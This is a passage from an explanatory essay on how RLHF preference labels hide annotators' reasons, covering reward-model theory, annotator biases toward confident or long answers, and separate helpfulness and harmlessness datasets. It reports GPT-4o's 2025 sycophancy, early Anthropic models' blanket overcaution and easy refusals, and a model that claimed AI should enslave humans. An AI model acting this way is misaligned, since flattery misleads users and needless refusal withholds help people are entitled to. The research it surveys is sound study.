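|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

RLHF picks the direct strategy, although the cautious one is worth more in total. No other method could reliably pick the better strategy from the rankings alone, because if the cautious strategy were worth only 0.1 on each question, every ranking would stay the same but the direct strategy would be the best choice.

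Their general theorem covers any starting model and any training method that uses only comparisons. In every case, some set of values makes the best available model better than the chosen one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With 100 times as many strategies, this guaranteed worst-case factor is about ten times as large. The theorem holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. When choices are noisy and depend on the ratio of values, as described above, the factor grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

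These are worst cases, and nobody can count the strategies in a real language model, so the theorem doesn't predict the loss in any actual project. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the problem may arise in models that check and correct their own reasoning. Self-correction prevents some serious mistakes but makes many correct answers longer than necessary. They gave Gemini 2.0 Pro pairs of correct answers to 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, and it usually preferred the answer without self-corrections. This test used an AI judge instead of human annotators and included no pairs in which self-correction had fixed a wrong answer.

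The remedy may not require annotators to label the strength of every preference. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that a small number of cardinal judgements can keep the loss within a constant factor, and that number grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Annotators could supply these judgements by stating the size of some preferences or by flagging especially bad responses. For the chicken question, flagging B would be enough to distinguish the dangerous answer from the misspelt one.

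## Why a single judgement does not show the annotator's reason

Suppose two annotators compare two answers to a question about how long cooked chicken keeps. Response A is correct but terse, while response B is friendly, detailed and wrong. Both annotators choose A, one because they know that chicken doesn't keep for ten days, as B claims, and the other because they wanted a short answer and have no idea how long chicken keeps. Both choices enter the training data as the same label, so a reward model trained on them can't learn whether the annotators chose A for its accuracy or its brevity. Asking how much better A is wouldn't reveal the reason either, since both annotators might strongly prefer it.

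### Two reasons, one label

Imagine a very simple reward model that uses only two features of a response, whether it is accurate and whether it is brief. Each feature counts as 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is a weighted sum:

*r* = *w*₁ × accurate + *w*₂ × brief

The weights (1, 0) describe someone who cares only about accuracy, and (0, 1) someone who cares only about brevity. The table adds a new response, E, which is just "Ten days."

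| Response | Accurate | Brief | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, terse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: wrong, detailed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: correct, long-winded | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E: wrong, terse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With either set of weights, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 73% chance of beating B, and the loss is 0.31. Both sets fit the label equally well, but the accuracy weights give D a 73% chance of beating E, while the brevity weights give it 27%. A language model trained with the brevity weights would learn to keep its answers short whether or not they were right.

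Many other weights fit just as well, because any two that add up to 1 give A the same lead over B. Even (3, −2) fits, although it penalises brevity. A thousand more judgements of A and B would help estimate the sum of the weights more precisely, but not how to divide it between them. If the developer adds a penalty for large weights, training produces (0.5, 0.5), and D ties with E, although neither annotator would call them equal.

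People routinely infer why someone made a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student likes small classes or the liberal arts, not that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. They base that guess on what they know about people, since the choice alone doesn't show the reason. By contrast, a standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference it can represent as an equally plausible cause.

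Reward models start out as language models, which can give sensible explanations of a choice when prompted. But Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary training ties the changes in a model's parameters to such explanations. They cite a model that researchers trained to write insecure code, and that then produced statements that AI should enslave humans.

### When more varied comparisons help

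The simplest remedy is to have annotators compare D with E. Someone who chooses D values accuracy over brevity, at least for this question. Comparing A with D isolates brevity, because both are correct. To estimate the weights of ten features, a developer needs at least ten pairs whose differences are linearly independent, meaning that no difference is a sum of multiples of the others. Annotators also make mistakes, so each kind of pair needs many judgements.

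Real responses differ in far more than ten ways. Wojtowicz and colleagues represent each text with 4,096 numbers, but each participant in their experiments made only 20 choices. A developer can pool the choices of many people, but this mixes their reasons.

More pairs don't help if the features always occur together. A model might answer briefly when it knows the storage time and pad its answer when it doesn't. Every accurate response would then be brief, and the developer would have to write responses like D and E to separate the two features. A feature the developer hasn't thought of causes a similar problem. If A also sounds more confident than B, a reward model limited to accuracy and brevity will attribute the choice to one of those, even though the annotator may have chosen A because it sounded confident.

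An annotator's beliefs can also be mistaken for their values. Someone who cares about accuracy but thinks ten days is correct will choose E over D, and so will someone who only wants a short answer. Even perfectly estimated weights only describe what an annotator usually cares about, which may not be why they chose A this time.

### Which errors lower an overall score

If overall scores reflected every important quality, it would matter less that annotators don't give reasons. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this on 900 texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models had written most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. Another group checked it for ten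 types of error:

- harmful or offensive content
- mistakes in grammar or spelling
- exceeding a chatbot's limits, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors. Each error type's weight is the expected drop in score when a text has that error and its other errors stay the same. Six of the ten types lowered the score, refusals most of all. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller weights. On this evidence, annotators would mark down response C, which refuses to answer the chicken question, more than B, which gives a dangerous answer.

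Annotators may care about facts and still have missed the errors. The workers who looked for errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and earned £0.60 per pair of texts, while those who gave overall scores were not told to check and earned £0.30. Workers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and inconsistent labels tend to make a regression weight smaller.

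The four error types with no weight were also the rarest. The regression method, lasso, sets an error's weight to zero unless the error improves the predictions enough, which is hard for a rare error to do. In lasso's usual form, with the setting that Hosking and colleagues report, an error present in 0.3% of texts would have to lower the score by more than three points out of five to get any weight. Workers marked about 0.3% of the texts as harmful, so the study can't show how much harm matters to annotators. The researchers expect that harmful content would lower scores if it were more common.

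Asking about each error separately may not solve the problem, because workers don't always keep the criteria apart. Hosking and colleagues tested this by sometimes pairing a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. For the chicken question, that might be a correct answer about rice. Workers rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They rightly marked it as irrelevant more often, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in it. A correct statement about rice is correct whatever the question was, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request.

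Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form a general impression first and then find errors to match it. Checking for errors also influences the overall score. Workers who checked for errors before scoring gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of workers who had not.

### Confidence and length

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of responses by giving the models hidden instructions to write, for example, cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 responses for errors, and the researchers checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

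| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most factual errors in the cautious responses, where the researchers found the fewest. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' figures come from only about 60 responses per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is much too large to be due to chance, especially for assertive responses.

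Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality (0.68), as did complex language (0.53). Annotators may like a confident tone, or good answers may seem more confident to them. If tone does sway them, they rate a confident mistake higher both because they like the tone and because they are less likely to notice the mistake. Hosking and colleagues cite research by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

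Training on such judgements could make models more assertive. At the same level of quality, workers rated Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, as more assertive than the other models. This is weak evidence, as the models also differed in size, developer and training data. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, and the prompts were mostly harmless and easy to understand, so the error rates are a poor guide to current models. Hurried readers' tendency to trust a confident tone has probably changed less.

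Length is just as hard to interpret. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. A longer response can contain more useful information or merely look thorough, but the label is the same either way, and a reward model that learns to favour length will favour padding too. In Bansal and colleagues' data, however, length made almost no difference.

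### What a reward model learns from mixed reasons

In the example so far, each set of weights describes one annotator. Suppose instead that half the annotators care only about accuracy and half only about brevity. They split evenly between D and E. Without a record of who made each choice, the even split looks like indifference, as with the two judges of roast pork.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, knowledge or mood, or the criterion they applied. Their proof, mentioned earlier, shows that training ranks responses by their average chance of winning (the Borda count).

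Suppose 60% of annotators want a short answer, which they value at 1, and the other 40% want a correct answer, which they value at 10. Annotators choose at random when they see no difference in the quality they care about.

| Response | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, terse | 1 | 10 | 83% | 4.6 |
| E: wrong, terse | 1 | 0 | 57% | 0.6 |
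| D: correct, long-winded | 0 | 10 | 43% | 4.0 |
| B: wrong, detailed | 0 | 0 | 17% | 0 |

The reward model scores E above D, although D is worth far more on average. Each annotator followed a sensible rule, and the data lack only a record of which rule each one used.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on the preferences of its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but the few who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal.

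Hidden context is harmless when it shifts the value of each response independently, with the same spread for every response and no unusual pattern, because the reward model still ranks responses by their average value. Occasional lapses of attention might meet these conditions, but knowledge of food safety does not, since it affects judgements of B and E much more than those of A and D.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a limit like Whitfill and Slocum's, that comparisons alone can't always reveal the order of average values. The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. In the example, annotators who want a correct answer have no preference between B and E. If they always voted for B, they would lower E's average chance of winning from 57% to 50%, which would help D.

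A developer can at least measure how much hidden context there seems to be. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The range is wide when annotators' choices about such responses conflict in ways that the text doesn't explain. They summarise the result as follows:

*r*² = variation between responses / (variation between responses + average variation within a response)

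An *r*² of 1 would mean that the text explains all the variation. The test used Anthropic's published comparisons, in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. One version of the method gave an *r*² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. The other gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. With both versions, combining the data without recording the criterion lowered the figure, as the theory predicts. The versions differ so much on the same data that a single value means little, and a low value shows that something is missing without identifying it.

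### Asking an AI model to guess the reasons

Researchers have tried to infer annotators' reasons from judgements already collected. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) showed GPT-4o 18,319 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, told it which response had won and asked it to explain why. It produced 4,469 different reasons, which the researchers merged into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the pairs. The most common were clarity (48% of pairs), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). Most pairs had two categories.

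Vodrahalli and colleagues then showed 50 people some of the same pairs and winners and asked them to pick likely reasons from a list. Participants picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time. The researchers conclude from this that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

This conclusion goes too far, because nobody asked the original voters for their reasons. The participants were guessing strangers' reasons, as GPT-4o had. If they saw that A had beaten B, most would probably say that A won because it was accurate, even if the voter had only wanted a short answer. The agreement shows that GPT-4o's explanations are plausible, but not that they are correct.

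### Finding the features that predict choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest which features matter instead of asking a model to explain each choice. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few features from a limited set, here about four out of 32.
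2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its actual values significantly better than chance.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same.

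The first two steps show, without using annotators' choices, which preferences a dataset could measure given how its responses differ. For instance, if all the responses to the chicken question said three to four days, the labels couldn't show whether annotators cared about accuracy.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. Two of these, PRISM and Community Alignment, both asked annotators to start conversations about values, but they measured different things. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they answered at all. Community Alignment used one model to write four responses that deliberately reflected diverse values, so they differed more in content.

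The table shows some of the effects Movva and colleagues found in the five datasets they discuss most. The other two they studied were the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for Tülu 3.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
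| Anthropic's comparisons | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

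Direct answers and structured formatting did well across the datasets, but most other preferences depended on the setting. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and Arena data but less likely in Anthropic's. Developers who mix such datasets combine judgements made by conflicting standards, and the dataset each judgement came from becomes another piece of hidden context.

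Preferences also varied within a dataset. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so the researchers could estimate that 18% of its annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, although annotators overall strongly preferred lists. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would learn only the majority's preference.

The features predicted choices fairly well, averaging 0.67 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, compared with 0.77 for a trained reward model. But in Anthropic's data, they improved on guessing only 30% as much as the reward model did, which leaves much of what guided those annotators unexplained.

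### Why a predictive feature may not be the reason

The sustainability result in the table probably reflects a dislike of responses that fit the question poorly, rather than a political preference. About three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response suggested renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. In this dataset, mentioning sustainability and fitting the question poorly tended to occur together, just as accuracy and brevity do in A.

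Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features only correlate with annotators' choices, but add that a model can learn a feature whether or not that feature caused the choices. A reward model trained on this data might give lower scores to any response that mentions sustainability, even when the user had asked about it.

To test what a reward model learns from the refusal feature, they swapped the winner and the loser in up to 1,000 Arena pairs where that feature was strongest, then retrained the model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. This is good evidence that the original labels had made the reward model less safe. It does not show whether the voters wanted the harmful content, disliked being refused or were testing the models' limits.

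The method is also poorly suited to the chicken question. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is right. If accuracy decided a choice, the method would tend to attribute the choice to a feature it can detect, such as a direct tone. Controlling for length also removes part of the real reason if annotators like long responses because they contain more information.

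For a subset of Community Alignment, annotators also wrote down their reasons. An AI judge matched 60.4% of 5,000 such explanations to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. But the judge counted a match if the explanation mentioned the same topic, even if the annotator's preference ran in the opposite direction. Active features are also the ways in which the two responses differ, so any sensible comment on the pair has a good chance of matching one.

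Wojtowicz and colleagues let people see and correct the inferred reasons. Their 899 participants chose between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some participants saw statements about what they seemed to like, such as emotional depth, and could keep or remove each one. These corrections made predictions of their other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate for moral dilemmas, but made no significant difference for films (−0.7 points). Participants in the film task still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections, which shows that people can approve of an account of their reasons that predicts their behaviour no better than the one it replaced.

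### What thumbs-up ratings rewarded in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

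The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up may mean the answer was correct, pleasant or in agreement with the user. Someone who has already eaten week-old chicken and asks whether it was safe may well prefer "Don't worry, it's fine" to the truth. If enough users reward reassurance, the model learns to reassure, and the ratings don't record which thumbs-ups were for accuracy.

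In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for the model's sycophancy. Its later, more cautious account describes ratings as one of several changes, along with the use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this probably made the shift worse.

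This is credible, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI calls it an early assessment, and neither statement includes data or a version of the model trained without the ratings. Because the company combined several changes in one update, outsiders can't separate their effects, just as they can't tell from a preference for A over B whether A won for its accuracy or its brevity. Not all audiences reward agreeableness, either. Movva and colleagues found that optimistic responses without criticism did better in Community Alignment, while responses that stressed problems and negative consequences did better on Reddit.

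OpenAI's tests before the release partly relied on the same kind of judgement. It gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between responses and how they used ChatGPT. The results were good, as one would expect if the model had learned to please people. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly mentioned sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it in its launch process. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it. Afterwards, it began adding tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user ratings look good.

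## Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately

An annotator who ranks response C (a refusal to answer the chicken question) above response B (a friendly answer that recommends ten days) may find C more useful or only less dangerous. A developer can learn the reason by asking separately which response is more helpful and which is less harmful.

The best-known list of such criteria comes from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) call an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words because the terms are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want from such a system.

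Askell and colleagues don't claim that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are fundamentally different. If being harmed is never in a person's interest, and withholding something that is in their interest always harms them, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same. Askell and colleagues separated the two because it is easier in practice to tell active harm from a withheld benefit. Honesty could also be part of the other two, since people value it, but Askell and colleagues thought it important enough to list. They considered adding a fourth criterion, "handleable", for systems that respond to feedback and carry out instructions as intended. The number of criteria is therefore a practical choice that depends on which failures a developer wants to notice.

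Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict in two ways. An honest answer may hurt the feelings of the person who asked for it, or an answer may help one person harm others, as when someone asks how to build a bomb. If all three criteria come down to a person's overall interests, a conflict that involves only one person is superficial, because some answer serves that person best. A conflict between people is harder to resolve, because someone has to decide whose interests come first.

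### How developers collect separate judgements

For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept the overall score from 1 to 7 and added eleven yes/no questions about each response. According to Ouyang and colleagues, these covered:

- failing to follow the instruction
- meeting the constraints in the instruction
- making up information
- being inappropriate for a customer assistant
- sexual content
- violent content
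- encouraging violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm, or failing to discourage it
- denigrating a protected group
- harmful advice
- expressing an opinion
- expressing a moral judgement

OpenAI had first asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because annotators had to speculate too much about how customers would use the text. The narrower questions were more useful for comparing models. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the response should come from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But most of the other problems were too rare to reveal significant differences between models. OpenAI did not use the answers to these questions to train the reward model.

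Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one task, annotators asked a model for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, known as red-teaming, they tried to make the model help with something like a bank robbery or use abusive language, and picked the more harmful response. The base dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers later added 74,000 comparisons for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness. Honesty had no dataset of its own, and the instructions treated it as part of helpfulness, although the researchers didn't expect annotators to check many facts.

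Meta divided the work similarly for *Llama 2*, but collected over 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate stages, with different instructions. In the safety stage, they also recorded whether each response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs Meta kept, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Meta excluded pairs in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer response. This removed the pairs in which safety and preference conflicted most clearly.

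In Anthropic's and Meta's designs, annotators compare each pair of responses on only one of the two qualities. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), they judged each pair on both. They first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the two responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide which quality mattered more. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that complies ranks higher for helpfulness, and the one that refuses and mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

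The same research group at Peking University then built a larger collection, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). It contains 265,000 responses labelled using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. It also contains 166,800 preferences, some for helpfulness and harmlessness separately and some for both together. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) reports 83,400 pairs with separate judgements, half the total.

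| Collection | What annotators judged | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Each response overall and on 11 yes/no questions, then a ranking | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
| Anthropic | Each pair on helpfulness or harmfulness | 118,000 and 44,000 comparisons |
| Llama 2 | Each pair on helpfulness or safety | 1.4 million comparisons in total |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Each pair on helpfulness and harmlessness, and each response as safe or unsafe | 83,400 pairs |

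Feedback can be split into separate ratings without including one for harmlessness. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, for example, uses five scales to rate different aspects of an answer's quality, but none measures harm.

Researchers still use the older collections. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains one model on Anthropic's comparisons and another on 10,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF.

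### Why Anthropic regretted asking for the worse response

Anthropic asked red-teamers to pick the more harmful response because it wanted to see how badly the models could behave. The red-teamer then continued the conversation from the chosen response, so these conversations tended to get more harmful with every turn.

Having crowdworkers pick the more harmful of two responses taught the reward model what to avoid but very little about what a good response to a harmful request looks like. A good response might explain why the request is harmful and try to change the user's mind, which Bai and colleagues call "hostage negotiation". Their training data included no sophisticated responses of this kind after the first turn. A model could get a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful.

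Earlier in the project, many of the trained models responded to anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated caution. For instance, they recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, but their helpfulness scores were still ordinary. The researchers concluded that they had trained the models too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

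Bai and colleagues advise others to have annotators pick the better response instead, though they thought this would require clearer instructions. In early versions of the experiment, annotators sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful response, which often led to errors in the data.

### Turning two judgements back into one score

Reinforcement learning tries to raise a single number, so a developer who has asked two questions eventually has to combine the answers. Anthropic did this by training one reward model on a mixture of both datasets. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may learn to recognise the type of request and then apply the matching standard. The balance between the standards depends on how much of each dataset the developer includes. A developer can also adjust it by giving one kind of comparison more weight:

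total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion). Larger models seem better at learning both standards at once. However, neither λ nor the data mixture directly specifies how much helpfulness the reward model will give up for a safer response.

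The other approach is to train two reward models and combine their scores. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A full answer explains what each mixture does, and a cautious answer only warns against mixing bleach with anything else. On scales from 0 to 1, the full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the cautious answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. The winner depends on the rule for combining the scores:

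| Rule | Full answer | Cautious answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.5 for helpfulness | 0.55 | 0.65 | Cautious |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 for helpfulness | 0.69 | 0.55 | Full |
| Llama 2's rule, ordinary prompt | 0.9 | 0.4 | Full |
| Llama 2's rule, prompt tagged as risky | 0.2 | 0.9 | Cautious |
| Harmlessness of at least 0.5 required | Not allowed | 0.4 | Cautious |

The weights for helpfulness and harmlessness in the weighted sum add up to 1. The two answers tie when the weight for helpfulness is about 0.58, so moving it from just below that value to just above it reverses which answer scores higher, even if no annotator changes their judgement.

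*Llama 2* switches between the two scores instead of adding them. Meta tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. The reward is based on the safety score for responses to these prompts and for any response with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise, it is based on the helpfulness score. This rule can create sudden jumps. If the full answer's safety score rose from 0.14 to 0.16 on an ordinary prompt, the score used for its reward would rise from 0.14 to 0.9, its helpfulness score. The threshold also misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test, it caught only 55% of them, though 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

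### Setting a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues make the language model as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. They train an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second one, the cost model, on the harmlessness judgements. A higher cost, *c*, means a more harmful response. The loss for a pair has three parts:

loss = −log σ(*c*(more harmful) − *c*(less harmful)) − log σ(*s*₁ × *c*₁) − log σ(*s*₂ × *c*₂)

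The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the other two, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two responses, and *s* is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. These two parts push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Ordinary rankings don't show whether either response is acceptable, and these two parts supply that information. Suppose that both responses are unsafe and that the cost model gives them 1 and −1. The order is right, so the first part of the loss is only 0.13, but the total is 1.75 because one of the unsafe responses has a cost below zero. Costs of 3 and 1 are the same distance apart, but both are above zero, so the total falls to 0.49.

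*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the goal of training as follows, where *r* is the helpfulness score and *d* is the limit:

maximise average *r*, subject to average *c* ≤ *d*

To enforce the limit, the training program subtracts a penalty for harm from the helpfulness score:

combined score = *r* − λ × (*c* − *d*)

Here λ is the weight given to harm. The training program raises it when the model's average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. If we treat 1 minus the harmlessness score as the cost, the full answer about cleaning products has a cost of 0.8 and the cautious one a cost of 0.1. The full answer scores higher while λ is below about 0.71, and the cautious one scores higher above that. This is the same tipping point as a helpfulness weight of 0.58 in the weighted sum. With a limit, the program still uses a weight, but it finds the weight during training.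 Dai and colleagues report that adjusting the weight this way balanced the two goals better than fixing it did.

Their original goal was to keep every response within the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks because the requirement applies to every possible response, so the actual method limits only the average.

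A limit on average harm can still permit many harmful responses. With a limit of 0.5, a model could give the full answer 57% of the time and the cautious one 43% and still meet the limit. The average also covers all prompts, so very safe responses to many questions can offset a dangerous response to one. A developer can set a stricter limit, but that also restricts the model on questions that pose little danger.

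Later methods try to improve on this. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. The paper's own method, LARA, applies the trade-off while the model is generating text. It avoids training the language model, which Safe RLHF requires in addition to training a reward model and a cost model.

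### Do the two qualities conflict?

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one of the two qualities did far worse than chance at predicting judgements of the other.

A score near 50% would have meant that learning about one quality was useless for judging the other, but a score well below 50% means that the model systematically rated the wrong response higher. In the red-teaming data, this happens because the more detailed and obliging response to a request such as help with a robbery is usually the more harmful one. A model that has learned to rate detail highly will therefore pick it. Similarly, a model that has learned only to avoid harm may rate an evasive answer to a harmless question above a helpful one.

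The results in *Llama 2* look quite different. The table shows how often Meta's two reward models predicted annotators' choices:

| Test data | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

The helpfulness model was almost as good as the safety model at predicting safety judgements, probably mainly because Meta trained each model on some of the other kind of data. Bai and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of the two let one model do well on both qualities. SteamSHP-XL, an outside reward model for helpfulness, did behave as they would have predicted. It was right on 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons but only 34.2% of the harmlessness ones, where picking the response it scored lower would have been right more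 often.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict mainly when a user wants something harmful, and a model that can recognise such requests can usually satisfy both. For the chicken question, response A is both the most helpful and one of the least harmful. I would not treat the scores below chance as evidence of a general conflict, because Anthropic's two datasets contain different requests as well as different judgements, and annotators wrote the red-teaming prompts to provoke a conflict.

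### Do annotators keep the qualities apart?

Datasets with two judgements of the same pair should give better evidence, because both judgements concern the same request. Ji and colleagues show two such pairs. In one, a user whose company is being sued by the government wants to bribe an official. One response explains how to do it, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The annotators ranked the warning higher for helpfulness as well as harmlessness. In the other pair, both responses explain how to break into a government database. The annotators ranked one higher for helpfulness and the other higher for harmlessness, so they distinguished the two qualities at least in this case.

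The bribery case is harder to interpret because its helpfulness label fits two explanations. Annotators rated the warning as more helpful, whereas in the serial killer example they preferred the response that complied. They may have thought that a lawyer would help the user more than a bribe would. Or they may have been reluctant to call criminal advice helpful, in which case the helpfulness label partly reflects harmlessness.

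The PKU-SafeRLHF procedure makes this kind of mixing more likely because annotators received the safety labels from the previous stage, along with comments from GPT-4, when they ranked the responses. An annotator who has just read that a response is unsafe may find it harder to judge its helpfulness on its own. In Hosking and colleagues' test with mismatched answers, workers who saw that a response was irrelevant also found more factual errors in it, and annotators may be no better at separating helpfulness from harmlessness.

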